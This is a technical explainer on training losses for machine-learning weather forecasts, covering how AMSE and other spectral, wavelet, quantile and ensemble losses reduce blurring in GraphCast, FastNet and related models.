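The rollout grew in five stages from one step to 12, or three days. The first stage had 25,000 batches of eight examples and the last had 1,250, but they took about the same computing time (7.7 and 7.4 GPU-days) because a 12-step rollout runs the network 12 times per example. The whole procedure took 26.2 GPU-days. DeepMind's checkpoint had already gone through 12-step training, but going back to single steps and lengthening the rollout again had worked better in earlier tests on a 1° grid.

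Subich and colleagues then compared the retrained model with the original over 2022, a year neither had trained on. They used HRES analyses both to start the forecasts and to verify them.

### From 1,250 km to 160 km

The experiment's best-known result is that GraphCast's effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures come from different criteria.

At five days, the original GraphCast has lost a quarter of the true variance by wavenumber 32, a wavelength of 1,250 km. Subich and colleagues take this as its effective resolution, though they call the 25% cutoff somewhat arbitrary. The cutoff doesn't work for the retrained model because its amplitude ratio dips slightly at intermediate scales and then recovers at finer ones, so a small change in the cutoff could greatly change the estimated resolution. In long forecasts the retrained model has too much energy at the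 finest scales, so they instead use the point where its amplitude ratio rises above 1, near wavenumber 250, or 160 km.

The spectra show that the original model has clearly too little energy at wavelengths below 1,250 km, while the retrained model has roughly the right amount down to 160 km and too much below that. Calling this an eightfold improvement is misleading because the first limit marks where features become too weak and the second where they become too strong. The second criterion would be useless for the original model, which could meet it just by being too smooth at fine scales.

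A forecast with the right amount of energy can still have features in the wrong places. Subich and colleagues filtered 3.5-day forecasts of winter storm Eunice, which hit north-western Europe in February 2022, to bring out features smaller than about 800 km. The original and retrained models produced very similar patterns, but the retrained model's were stronger. We would expect this if AMSE mainly restores the strength of the conditional mean, although a single storm is weak evidence.

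Subich and colleagues also tested the model after the first stage of training, which used only six-hour forecasts. Its excess energy began near wavenumber 90, which gives an effective resolution of about 450 km, and in longer forecasts its coherence was lower at every scale. Training over a rollout thus reduced the noise and improved the forecast, but it probably also caused the slight smoothing at intermediate scales. They suspect the smoothing occurs because each forecast in a rollout has to be both accurate and a good starting point for the next step, a requirement that AMSE doesn't address.

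### Cyclones and surface winds

Tropical cyclones are a good test of the loss because their position and strength depend on different spatial scales. Wind patterns thousands of kilometres across steer the storms, and models trained on MSE already predict these patterns well. The storms themselves are small enough that models trained on MSE underestimate their strength.

Subich and colleagues compared cyclones in the original and retrained GraphCast with IBTrACS, an international archive of observed storm tracks and strengths, using forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022. Storms in the original model were too weak, and increasingly so at longer lead times, while those in the retrained model stayed about as strong as in the HRES analyses. The two models had equivalent position errors. For example, five days ahead, both placed Hurricane Ian, the most intense Atlantic storm of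 that season, within about 125 km of its true position, but the original model made it unrealistically weak.

The HRES analyses also understate the strength of cyclones, and a model trained with AMSE can't learn about winds that are missing from its training data. At North American weather stations in the winter of 2022, the 98th percentile of wind speed was about 11.5 m/s in observations but only about 10 m/s in the HRES analyses. Five-day forecasts from the retrained model had nearly the same distribution of wind speeds as the analyses, while those from the original model were too weak at every percentile, especially in summer. This comparison ignores when and where the strong winds occurred, so a model could do well on it while forecasting strong winds on the wrong days.

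Fine-tuning hardly changed the forecasts of temperature extremes near the ground. Much of the fine detail in surface temperature follows land elevation, which GraphCast receives as a fixed input, so the original model had little smoothing to correct.

### How much of the gain came from AMSE?

A model could match the right spectrum by adding noise unrelated to the weather. To check for this, Subich and colleagues grouped forecasts into lagged ensembles. Each consists of nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart and apply to the same moment, so a five-day ensemble contains forecasts between three and seven days old. They scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average distance between the members and the truth minus half the average distance between members. Lower is better. (The paper prints a plus sign between the two terms, presumably a misprint, since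 it would penalize any increase in spread.)

The retrained model generally had a lower CRPS than the original, but it had also trained for longer. Subich and colleagues therefore put two more copies of the checkpoint through the same five stages, one with MSE and one with mean absolute error. These are the results at five days:

| Model | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (°C) | Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | West–east wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
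|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Retrained on MSE | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Retrained on mean absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Retrained on AMSE, one step only | 94.7 | 0.721 | 0.558 | 1.485 |
| Retrained on AMSE, all stages | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

Further training on plain MSE is enough to improve geopotential and temperature forecasts. At 7.5 days, AMSE lowers the CRPS for geopotential by 5.7% compared with the original checkpoint, but retraining on MSE lowers it by 4.2%, so roughly three quarters of the gain comes from the extra training rather than the new loss. The humidity results favor AMSE more, because retraining on MSE barely changes the score. For wind, AMSE hardly improves on the original checkpoint at five days and is slightly worse at 2.5 days.

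The model retrained on mean absolute error has a better CRPS than the AMSE model in eight of 12 cases (four variables at lead times of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 days), although its forecasts are still too smooth. The first term of the CRPS is the ensemble members' mean absolute error, so this model was trained directly on a large part of the score. The AMSE model scores better in the other four cases, geopotential and temperature at 5 and 7.5 days.

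In the spectra, both controls remained blurred at fine scales and only the AMSE model became sharp, so extra training can't account for the sharpness. The AMSE loss probably also explains the improvement in cyclone strength, but Subich and colleagues report only spectra and CRPS for the controls. For cyclones and station winds, they compare the AMSE model only with the original checkpoint.

AMSE also increased the spread of the lagged ensembles, which had been too small, without much changing the error of the ensemble mean. This error slightly favors smooth models, because the squared error of a nine-member mean includes a ninth of the variance among its members. When Subich and colleagues corrected for this, the AMSE model did a little better. Results were weakest for rainfall, where CRPS got worse at short lead times and improved only slightly at long ones.

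### FastNet's extra weights

FastNet works much like GraphCast. It transfers weather data from the grid to a coarser mesh of points, passes information between connected points 16 times, and transfers the result back to the grid. In the 1° version, neighbouring mesh points are about 2° apart. Dunstan and colleagues trained it on ERA5 from 1980 to 2020 and tested it on 2022.

Fine-tuning with the adjusted loss also required rescaling each variable's loss and giving more weight to small features. One year of data was enough to calculate the scaling because other years gave almost the same values. If variance falls as k⁻³, wavenumber 100 has a thousandth of the variance of wavenumber 10. FastNet's weight grows as k to the power √3 (about 1.73), with a minimum of 1. Where the weight exceeds that minimum, it raises the ratio from 1/1,000 to about 1/19, so large scales still count most.

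GraphCast became sharp without any weight on wavenumber, so AMSE doesn't require this weight. Dunstan and colleagues report no forecast scores for a version without the weight, and they describe all their settings as a proof of principle that further tuning could improve.

The researchers first trained FastNet with MSE, on single steps and then on rollouts of up to 12 steps, and added a further phase with AMSE. This phase began again with single steps, for 36,525 updates, followed by 7,305 updates each for rollouts of 2, 4, 8 and 12 steps. For the rollouts, they cut the learning rate, which controls how far one update can change the network, to a hundredth of its single-step value. They chose this schedule because it reduced blurring without raising RMSE much. The increase in RMSE is therefore small partly because of the schedule, and longer training or a higher learning rate might produce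 a different balance between blurring and RMSE.

The version with AMSE had an RMSE a few percent higher than the version without it. Both were better than the Met Office's physics-based global model at all lead times, except for 500 hPa geopotential, where they were better only from six days onward. A small increase in RMSE is expected because most of the variance lies at large scales, where coherence is high and the two losses nearly agree.

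The MSE version had less power than ERA5 at wavenumbers above about 10, and the deficit grew with lead time. The AMSE version kept its power over a much broader range of wavenumbers and changed less with lead time. It also forecast Hurricane Ian more realistically, with stronger winds and a clearer structure several days ahead. Both versions forecast too high a pressure at the storm's centre, probably because the grid cells are more than 100 km wide.

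Dunstan and colleagues also looked at all cases in 2022 in which the wind about 1.5 km above sea level exceeded 30 m/s. In forecasts three days ahead, the two versions had similar errors overall, but the errors combined differently. The MSE version more often predicted pressure that was too low together with winds that were too weak, which is physically odd because a deeper low normally has stronger winds. When the AMSE version made the winds too weak, it tended to make the low too shallow as well. It also overestimated strong winds more often than the MSE version did.

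### A honeycomb in the wind field

Both versions of FastNet had too much power near wavenumber 100, and the surplus grew with lead time. AMSE neither caused nor removed the surplus, which Dunstan and colleagues traced to the internal mesh. The mesh points are 2° apart, so the shortest wave the mesh can represent is 4° long, which corresponds to wavenumber 90.

The pattern is easiest to see in the geostrophic wind, the wind for which the effect of the Earth's rotation would exactly balance the force from pressure differences. Calculating it requires the slope of the pressure field between neighbouring grid points, and small ripples have steep slopes. In FastNet's forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023, the geostrophic wind had a honeycomb pattern whose cells matched the positions of the mesh points.

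To remove the pattern, the researchers added slopes to the loss. For every variable, they calculated the west-to-east and south-to-north slopes in both the forecast and the truth, and penalized the differences along with the errors in the variable itself. This works because a wave's slope is proportional to its wavenumber. An error at wavenumber 100 therefore adds 100 times as much squared slope error as one of the same amplitude at wavenumber 10.

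The calculation needs only two matrix multiplications and about 1% more memory, but the slopes had to be in the loss from the start. When Dunstan and colleagues added them only during fine-tuning, RMSE quickly got worse, and the honeycomb took about 30% as many updates as pre-training to fade. When they included the slopes from the start, the honeycomb disappeared even five days ahead, and the surplus near wavenumber 100 mostly vanished, though a little remained in geopotential.

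RMSE still rose. Dunstan and colleagues point to the Storm Ciarán forecast, in which the new version put the storm too far west at long lead times and so incurred the double penalty. That storm can't explain the scores they show, because it occurred in 2023 and the scores are for 2022. Similar displacements may have occurred throughout 2022, but the paper doesn't measure them.

A third change dealt with winds that were too slow. Weather models usually treat wind as two components, west–east and south–north. If the speed is certain but the direction isn't, forecasting too weak a wind gives the lowest squared error, for the same reason that MSE weakens a wave whose position is uncertain. Dunstan and colleagues replaced the two components in the loss with speed and direction, and gave speed five times the usual weight. The distribution of forecast speeds moved closer to the true one, but the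 strongest winds were still too rare, and at high speeds the direction became less accurate.

FastNet version 1.1 combines AMSE, the slopes and the new treatment of wind. AMSE and the slopes each raised RMSE when used alone, but Dunstan and colleagues found that the combined model's errors were very similar to those of a model trained on MSE. The honeycomb pattern did not return, and wind speeds were still better. At early lead times, forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential were still worse than those of the Met Office's physics-based model. Dunstan and colleagues think a larger weight on geopotential would fix this.

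### Faults to look for in the spectra

Between them, the two experiments produced five faults that amplitude ratio and coherence can reveal:

| Fault | Sign in the spectra | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | Amplitude ratio falls below 1 towards fine scales, and further with lead time | GraphCast and FastNet trained on MSE |
| Smoothing from rollout | A shallow dip in the ratio at intermediate scales, with recovery at finer ones | GraphCast after 12-step AMSE training |
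| Noise | Ratio rises above 1 at fine scales in long forecasts | GraphCast trained on AMSE, especially the one-step version |
| Mesh pattern | Extra power near the shortest wave the mesh can hold, under either loss | FastNet near wavenumber 100 |
| Loss of skill | Coherence falls below that of the comparison model, whatever the ratio | GraphCast after one-step AMSE training |

A single error value for the whole spectrum can hide these faults. Dunstan and colleagues measured the typical difference between the logarithms of the forecast and true power across all wavenumbers. For temperature and humidity, this error shrank at longer lead times because the mesh pattern added power at the finest scales while blurring removed it, and the two errors partly cancelled. When they left out wavenumbers above 50, the error grew with lead time, as expected.

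### Weather services that use the loss

AIGFS, a fine-tuned version of GraphCast, appears to be the first operational model with a loss of this kind. According to NOAA's *Change Log* (2025), the US weather agency introduced it in December 2025 with a "spectral harmonic loss function" to overcome the double penalty. Its forecasts of hurricane intensity improved greatly and are now comparable to those of GFS, the agency's physics-based model. The log doesn't include a formula, so the loss may differ from AMSE in detail. NOAA also changed the pressure-level weights and variable scaling in the same release, so the improvement can't all be credited to the loss.

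Canada's weather service, where AMSE originated, has built its own model, GEML, from the GraphCast code. The service uses GEML in a hybrid system for its main medium-range forecast. A physics-based model makes the forecast, while a procedure called spectral nudging keeps pulling its large-scale patterns towards GEML's. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced in May that the system was operational. But the version of GEML scheduled for it was trained on MSE rather than AMSE, according to *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling*, a set of slides by Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026).

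This makes sense because the operational system nudges only patterns longer than about 2,200 km, which MSE training leaves largely intact in the first days. Separovic and colleagues fine-tuned a second GEML on AMSE, with rollouts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 steps and the same number of batches at each stage as in the GraphCast experiment. Up to about day 5, its coherence matched that of the MSE version at all scales, so the extra detail did not make placement worse. After that, its large-scale coherence began to drop below that of the MSE version.

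The estimated gain in resolution for moving weather systems "in a strict sense" is a factor of two, from wavenumber 16 to 32, or from about 2,500 to 1,250 km. Such estimates depend heavily on the criterion. The AMSE version had slightly too much variance in the fixed seasonal patterns, though this was a very small part of the total.

Separovic and colleagues want to use the AMSE version of GEML for forecasts of up to 84 hours, which supply the conditions at the edges of Canada's kilometre-scale regional models. Because this version is sharp, the physics-based model can be nudged towards it at finer scales without taking on a blurred pattern. In trials for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the AMSE hybrid had 5–15% lower RMSE against weather balloons than the physics-based model alone, two to five days ahead. It was better than the MSE hybrid at short range, but up to 10% worse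 beyond day 3 in winter and day 6 in summer. The AMSE hybrid also nudged shorter wavelengths, lower levels of the atmosphere, and humidity, so the differences between the hybrids can't be attributed to the loss alone.

### AMSE late or throughout

Fine-tuning can be much shorter than in the GraphCast experiment. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, trained a general-purpose transformer network on quarter-degree ERA5 data. They kept the learning rate constant for most of the training and lowered it to zero over the last 5%, which is about 1,200 updates in a run of 24,000. When they switched from MSE to AMSE for only that last part, RMSE hardly changed and the 24-hour forecasts kept more power at fine scales. The humidity spectrum closely matched ERA5's. This supports the idea that a network can quickly change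 how strongly it represents small features, although they show spectra only for one day ahead. When they instead used the last 5% to train on four-step rollouts with MSE, RMSE fell and the forecasts became blurrier.

All these models were trained mostly with MSE. Subich and colleagues thought that training on AMSE throughout could help or hurt. Exposure to small features at full strength from the start might help a network learn to predict them, but the smoothing that MSE encourages early in training might make learning more stable and faster. They left a thorough test for later because it would need a lot of computing.

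Chappell and colleagues trained a regional FastNet with the wavelet form of the loss from the start. Early in training on the UK grid, the MSE of its rain forecasts levelled off while the wavelet loss kept falling, so the network was still learning something about the structure of rain that MSE did not measure. To score the finished model, they treated the grid points around each weather station as a small ensemble and calculated its CRPS, which reduces the penalty for small displacements. The wavelet model usually scored better than the MSE model, most clearly for wind. They caution that smaller local biases could also explain the better scores, which therefore don't prove that the model's features were only slightly misplaced.

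### PARADIS and the reversed Huber loss

Not everyone who knows AMSE has used it. Subich is also an author of *Learning to Advect*, whose model, PARADIS, trains on a reversed Huber loss. For an error e and a chosen threshold δ, this loss is

δ|e| if |e| is at most δ

½e² + ½δ² if |e| is larger

The reversed Huber loss grows in proportion to small errors and with the square of large ones. The ordinary Huber loss does the opposite, to limit the influence of outliers. The reversed version is meant to penalize very bad forecasts heavily and tolerate small errors. PARADIS uses a smoothed form, which shifts gradually from linear to quadratic growth as the error passes the threshold δ.

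This loss still rewards blurring because it compares forecast and truth one grid point at a time. For the storm that is equally likely to drop 10 mm on cell 3 or cell 4, with δ = 2 mm, putting all the rain in one cell gives a total loss of 0 if the guess is right and 104 if it is wrong, an average of 52. Putting 5 mm in each cell gives 29 every time.

PARADIS nevertheless keeps more fine-scale energy in 500 hPa geopotential than GraphCast or Aurora, and its coherence at fine scales is also higher. A model whose amplitude follows its coherence becomes sharper when it predicts small features better, even if the loss still favors smoothing. *Learning to Advect* attributes the extra energy mainly to PARADIS's design, which includes a component that moves features along learned paths instead of passing information from one grid point to the next. In 1° versions of the model, removing this component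 badly distorted the spectrum and sharply reduced coherence within three days.

A separate experiment compared the reversed Huber loss with MSE in otherwise identical 1° models. Over ten days, RMSE with the reversed Huber loss was equal or lower for the variables tested. The clearest gain was in surface temperature after about day 4, and humidity hardly changed. The experiment measured only RMSE and included no model trained on AMSE, so it gives a reason to prefer the reversed Huber loss to MSE but doesn't show which loss produces sharper forecasts. The full quarter-degree model is still weak at predicting storm strength. Across 91 tropical cyclones in 2020, its position errors were among the lowest of the models compared, but HRES had much smaller errors in central pressure throughout the five-day forecasts.

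## Other losses meant to keep forecasts sharp

A loss that compares forecast and truth point by point rewards blurring, and one that compares them wave by wave may too, depending on how it handles phase (the positions of the waves). It can ignore phase, score it separately from amplitude, or mix the two, as MSE does.

### Squared error on Fourier coefficients

In *MambaRain*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network for nowcasting, or forecasting rain over the next few hours from radar images. To counter blurring, they trained it on the squared difference between the complex Fourier coefficients of the forecast and true maps. By Parseval's theorem, this loss equals MSE apart from a constant factor. Yan, Foo and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss* that the gradients match as well, so this loss can't make forecasts any sharper than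 MSE does.

For strong radar echoes over south-eastern China, MambaRain still had a higher critical success index (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms) than the best network trained on MSE, 0.42 compared with 0.35. But the networks had different architectures, and MambaRain also used terrain height as an input. Its advantage must come from differences like these, because the losses are equivalent.

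Some developers give short waves more weight in the loss. Like weights on variables, these weights don't change the fact that the conditional mean minimizes the loss, although they may help a network that has not yet reached it.

Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, trained a small network to reproduce a fixed sum of ten sine waves. The curve had no uncertainty, but the network trained on MSE still learned the short waves slowly and finished with an error of 0.20. Adding a loss term on the Fourier coefficients reduced the error to 0.08 at best, and their own loss, which compares only energies, reduced it to 0.02. Missing detail can therefore come from slow learning as well as from unpredictable weather, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

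### Matching only the spectrum

The binned spectral power (BSP) loss of Chakraborty and colleagues groups waves into bins by wavelength and compares the energy in each bin:

BSP = the average over all bins of (1 − forecast energy / true energy)²

Adding a small constant to both energies avoids division by nearly zero. Because the comparison is relative, a bin with a thousandth of another bin's energy counts just as much. However, the penalty is asymmetric. It is 1 if the forecast removes all the energy from a bin or doubles it, but 81 if the forecast has ten times the correct energy.

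The formula for the BSP loss doesn't include the positions of the waves. On the ring of ten cells, a 10 mm storm in any cell has a loss of zero. A field with 2 mm of rain in nine cells and −8 mm in the tenth also has a loss of zero. In *Model-Driven Conditional Fourier Neural Operator for Spectrum-Consistent Synthetic Turbulence Generation*, Lin and Wang (2026) make random fields with a chosen spectrum by adding waves of the right amplitudes in random positions. With 10,000 waves, the spectrum was within about 8% of the target.

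The gradient of BSP can't correct position errors either. It changes the amplitude of each Fourier coefficient but not its phase, so the wave gets stronger or weaker without its crests moving. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore train on MSE + μ × BSP, where μ is a weight. MSE pulls the pattern towards the conditional mean and BSP restores its strength, so the combination has nearly the same target as AMSE. With a coherence of 0.6, a true power of 1 and μ = 1, the best amplitude ratio is 0.91. If the true power is only 0.01, the best ratio is above 0.99, because MSE contributes little to the loss there.

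In tests on idealized two-dimensional turbulence, a network trained on MSE became unstable in long rollouts, while the version with BSP stayed stable and kept a realistic spectrum for 900 steps. BSP did not significantly improve the correlation with the true flow. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a simpler chaotic system, the results depended strongly on the small constant in the formula. The largest value tested gave the lowest forecast error (0.13, against 0.21 for MSE) but a badly wrong spectrum. With no constant, the spectrum was far better and the error was 0.16.

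In *Learning to Refine*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare the logarithms of the two powers instead, so halving the power is penalized as much as doubling it. Their rainfall model forecasts a coarse pattern and then adds detail in steps. During training it also receives a smoothed copy of the true future map, whose level of detail varies between examples. The weight on the spectral term rises from zero to at most 0.01 as that copy becomes more detailed. The spectral term therefore counts most when the input already shows where most features are, and mean absolute error penalizes misplaced features throughout. In a real forecast, the model receives its own earlier output instead of the true map, so it can still misplace features. Zhou and colleagues report spectra about as realistic as those of models that generate random samples, but their architecture is also unusual, so both it and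 the loss may have contributed.

A spectral term can also remove unwanted detail. *Vernier* (Shah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refines 3 km HRRR forecasts to a 100 m grid. Its only training targets are observations from weather stations, which cover about 0.02% of the grid cells, so there is no true spectrum to match. Between stations, the network tended to copy field boundaries and other land-cover patterns into the wind forecasts.

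Shah and colleagues use a physics-based estimate of the wind over the terrain as a reference. In each band of wavelengths between 200 m and 3.2 km, they penalize the forecast only if its power exceeds 2.5 times the reference:

penalty = [log(forecast power / (2.5 × reference power))]² above the limit, and 0 below it

Over flat land, the surface data explained 71% of the fine-scale difference between forecast and reference without this cap, and 30% with it. The mean absolute error of wind speed rose from 0.836 to 0.853 m/s. The cap does not penalize a perfectly smooth wind field, so it discourages spurious detail but not blurring.

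### Amplitude and correlation as separate terms

Yan and colleagues wanted to replace MSE altogether for rainfall nowcasting. Their Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss (FACL), which predates AMSE by several months, has two parts:

amplitude loss = the average over all waves of (forecast amplitude − true amplitude)²

correlation loss = 1 − the correlation between all forecast and true coefficients

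AMSE compares the total power at each wavenumber, whereas the FACL amplitude loss compares every wave separately, so it also penalizes a forecast with too much power in one direction and too little in another. The correlation loss is coarser than its counterpart in AMSE, because it uses one correlation for the whole map. Weakening the entire forecast by a constant factor doesn't change that correlation, but removing unpredictable fine detail raises it, so the correlation loss rewards blurring when used alone. For example, if the storm is equally likely to be in cell 3 or cell 4, guessing one cell gives an average correlation loss of 0.5, while forecasting 5 mm in each gives 0.29.

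At each training step, Yan and colleagues randomly pick either the correlation part or the amplitude part of the loss, instead of adding the two together. Training starts with correlation only and gradually shifts to amplitude only, so the network learns where the features are before it learns how strong they should be.

The two parts of FACL were tested separately on videos of handwritten digits that drift with random changes of velocity. With the amplitude loss alone, the network produced nothing recognizable. With the correlation loss alone, its images were as blurred as those from MSE training. The combination gave sharp digits and raised the fractions skill score (FSS) from 0.65 to 0.82 compared with correlation alone, but MSE rose by 47%. On another set of videos, with complicated but predictable motion, the strongest networks gained nothing from FACL. This fits the theory, since the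 conditional mean that MSE training targets is already sharp when the scene is predictable.

Yan and colleagues also trained three networks on radar data from the United States, France and Hong Kong. FACL raised the FSS in seven of the nine comparisons and lowered it in two, although they write that it always improved the skill scores. On the French data, one network's critical success index fell from 0.44 to 0.42 with FACL when they compared single pixels, but rose from 0.39 to 0.60 after pooling the maps over blocks 16 pixels wide. This looks like an effect of the double penalty. FACL has no term for consistency between successive images, and the length of its final amplitude-only phase must be chosen carefully. On the US data, making this phase half of the training raised the mean absolute error by 16% and lowered the FSS compared with leaving it out.

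Wind allows a similar split at a single point, because it has two components. If the forecast speed is f, the true speed is s and the angle between the two winds is d, the squared error is

(f − s)² + 2fs(1 − cos d)

Under squared error, forecasting a weaker wind reduces the penalty for getting its direction wrong. Shah and colleagues remove this incentive by replacing fs, the product of the forecast and true speeds, with s² in the direction penalty. If the true speed is 10 m/s and the cosine of the direction error averages 0.8, the best forecast speed is 8 m/s under squared error and 10 m/s under the new loss. They found that Vernier noticeably underestimated winds without the change. Subich and colleagues considered the same substitution for AMSE.

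### Scoring position only at coarse scales

NeuralGCM is a Google model that combines a physics-based solver with neural networks. The loss for its deterministic version combines MSE on smoothed fields with a term that compares the spectrum at small scales. It therefore penalizes large features for being in the wrong place, but small ones only for having the wrong strength.

The ring of ten cells shows the effect of such a mixture. The table uses a simplified version of NeuralGCM's loss, with squared error up to wavenumber 2 and the amplitude term of AMSE beyond that. The last row compares average rain over windows of three cells.

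| Loss | Storm one cell off | Storm five cells off | No storm | 5 mm in the true cell and 5 mm next to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on Fourier coefficients | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Amplitudes only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.4 |
| AMSE | 20 | 20 | 30 | 9.7 |
| Squared error up to wavenumber 2, amplitudes beyond | 3.5 | 8 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Squared error of three-cell averages | 2.2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.6 |

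Under the mixture, a near miss scores better than a distant miss, and both score better than forecasting no storm. Blurring the forecast also no longer improves the score. When the storm is equally likely in two neighbouring cells, forecasting it in one of them gives an average loss of 1.8 (half of 3.5), while splitting the rain between them gives 3.2.

At small scales, random noise with the right spectrum scores as well as a perfect forecast. Someone also has to choose the cutoff between the two regimes, and the right cutoff depends on lead time because larger and larger features become unpredictable as the forecast goes on. AMSE avoids both problems but gives no credit for a near miss.

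Neighbourhood scores also reduce the penalty for small displacements, and developers can use them in training by replacing the rain threshold with a smooth step. In 2022, Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff trained networks to predict thunderstorms with various losses that filter the maps by neighbourhood or by scale before scoring them. Networks trained on an ordinary pixel-by-pixel loss did surprisingly well in comparison.

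The last row of the table suggests a limit to averaging over windows. A near miss now scores better than no storm, but a sharp guess still has about twice the average loss of the blurred forecast (1.1 against 0.56). Averaging over a window is linear, like the Fourier transform, so the conditional mean still minimizes the expected squared error.

A transport distance wouldn't favour spreading the rain, but such losses remain rare. Hunt (2025), in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!*, counts adversarial and transport-style losses among the few exceptions to squared error in rainfall modelling. A transport loss needs a quantity that can be moved, with roughly equal totals in the forecast and the truth. Rain can meet these conditions, but temperature and wind have no obvious quantity to move.

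### Shape and timing in a time series

Displacement is easier to handle along a single axis. A forecast of river flow or electricity demand may have a sudden rise of the right size at the wrong hour, and MSE penalizes it twice. Le Guen and Thome proposed a loss for this problem, called DILATE, in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (2019):

DILATE = α × shape error + (1 − α) × timing error

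The shape and timing errors both come from dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to match two curves as closely as possible. The shape error is the mismatch left after this alignment, and the timing error depends on how much the alignment shifted the curve. DILATE uses smoothed versions of both because training requires a gradient.

Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in hour 3. With ordinary time warping and squared differences, a forecast of 10 mm in any other hour has a shape error of zero and a timing error that grows with the delay. A forecast of 5 mm in each of hours 3 and 4 has a shape error of 50, and a dry forecast has a shape error of 100. DILATE can therefore distinguish a short delay from a long one, whereas AMSE can't tell whether rain on a map is misplaced by a short or long distance.

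Le Guen and Thome compared losses on identical networks. Training with DILATE gave better shape and timing scores than training with MSE in all six experiments, and the difference was significant in five for shape and three for timing. Training on time warping alone gave significantly worse timing and MSE than DILATE in every experiment, because that loss doesn't penalize delays. In their 2021 follow-up, *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria*, they considered putting the timing penalty inside the alignment but preferred to keep it outside, because an alignment that depends on both criteria separates shape and timing errors less clearly.

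*Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting* (2022) reports that networks trained on DILATE have about the same MSE as those trained on MSE. This is a little surprising because a sharp forecast of an uncertain event should have a higher MSE than a blurred one. The timing of changes in the test series was probably quite predictable. The method is difficult to extend to weather maps because a storm can move in any direction, rotate or split, whereas hours have a fixed order that limits the possible alignments.

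### Losses for rainfall

Squared error corresponds to assuming that errors follow a bell curve, which suits rain badly because rain is mostly zero, never negative and occasionally very heavy. Hunt recommends a loss called the Tweedie deviance. For observed rain y, forecast m and a chosen power p between 1 and 2, it is

2 × [y^(2−p) / ((1−p)(2−p)) − y × m^(1−p) / (1−p) + m^(2−p) / (2−p)]

Setting p = 0 gives squared error. With p between 1 and 2, the loss corresponds to a distribution with a nonzero chance of no rain and a long tail of heavy rain, in which the variance grows as the mean to the power p. Hunt estimated p to be about 1.2 for five-minute totals at a gauge in Reading, 1.6 to 1.9 for daily totals in several datasets, and close to 2 for monthly totals.

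Hunt then trained identical networks on each loss. In a test that added detail to coarse rain maps around Beijing, the network trained on the Tweedie deviance detected about 60% of the most extreme rain, compared with 50% for the one trained on squared error. In nowcasts for Kolkata, the Tweedie-trained network's mean absolute error in rainy pixels was about 2% lower after half an hour and 16% lower after two hours.

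But the Tweedie deviance doesn't remove the incentive to blur. Its slope with respect to the forecast m is 2(m − y)/m^p, so the expected loss is lowest when m is the average of the possible outcomes, whatever p is. For a storm equally likely in two cells, the best forecast is still 5 mm in each. A sharp guess does even worse than under MSE, because the loss grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero in a cell where it rains. Hunt's gains therefore probably come from learning the conditional mean of rain more accurately.

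Another common loss multiplies the squared error by a weight that increases with the observed rain. This changes the target, but it raises the amounts without making the pattern more realistic. If a cell with 10 mm of rain has ten times the weight of a dry one, the best forecast for the two-cell storm is 9.1 mm in both cells, a total of nearly twice the rain that will fall. When Yan and colleagues tried such a loss on the Hong Kong data, the critical success index rose from 0.28 to 0.35, but the mean absolute error increased by almost half because the network predicted far too much rain.

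Quantile losses make this overprediction deliberate and measurable. The 0.9 quantile is the amount that rain should stay below nine times out of ten. A network learns it from the pinball loss, which for a quantile q is

q × |y − m| if the forecast is too low

(1 − q) × |y − m| if it is too high

van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, trained one network to predict the median and the 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles of rain over the Netherlands up to an hour ahead. The median had an 8.6% lower MSE than the same kind of network trained on MSE. No forecast can beat the conditional mean on expected MSE, so the MSE-trained network must have been some way from its optimum. They suggest that predicting several quantiles helped the network learn more useful features.

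The results for rain of at least 20 mm per hour show what the higher quantiles add:

| Forecast | Share of heavy rain detected | Share of heavy-rain forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MSE | 5% | 87% |
| Median | 8% | 80% |
| 0.9 quantile | 28% | 86% |
| 0.95 quantile | 38% | 89% |

The 0.9 quantile forecast detected about five times as much heavy rain as the MSE forecast, with almost the same share of false alarms. For light rain, its share of false alarms was 44%, compared with 33% for the MSE forecast.

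Like MSE, the pinball loss treats each cell separately, so a map of quantiles does not show a possible rain field. If a single 10 mm storm is equally likely to hit any of three cells, the 0.9 quantile is 10 mm in all three. The map is useful for warning people in those cells, but it shows three storms where there will be only one.

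## Training an ensemble instead

AMSE keeps a deterministic forecast sharp, but the forecast is still a single map, even when two outcomes are equally likely. An ensemble can show both because it contains several forecasts, called members, for the same time. The network takes random numbers as an extra input, so running it again from the same starting state gives a different member. The loss has to score the members together, because scoring each one separately by its squared error would train them all towards the same blurred map.

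### Rewarding members that differ

Most such models train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Subich and colleagues used to compare GraphCast's lagged ensembles. For M members with values x in one grid cell, and a true value y,

CRPS = (1/M) × the sum of |x − y| over all members − (1/(2M²)) × the sum of |x − x′| over all ordered pairs of members

The second term rewards members for differing from one another. It is zero for a single forecast, so CRPS equals the absolute error. CRPS is a proper score, so its expected value is lowest when the ensemble matches the true distribution of outcomes in that cell.

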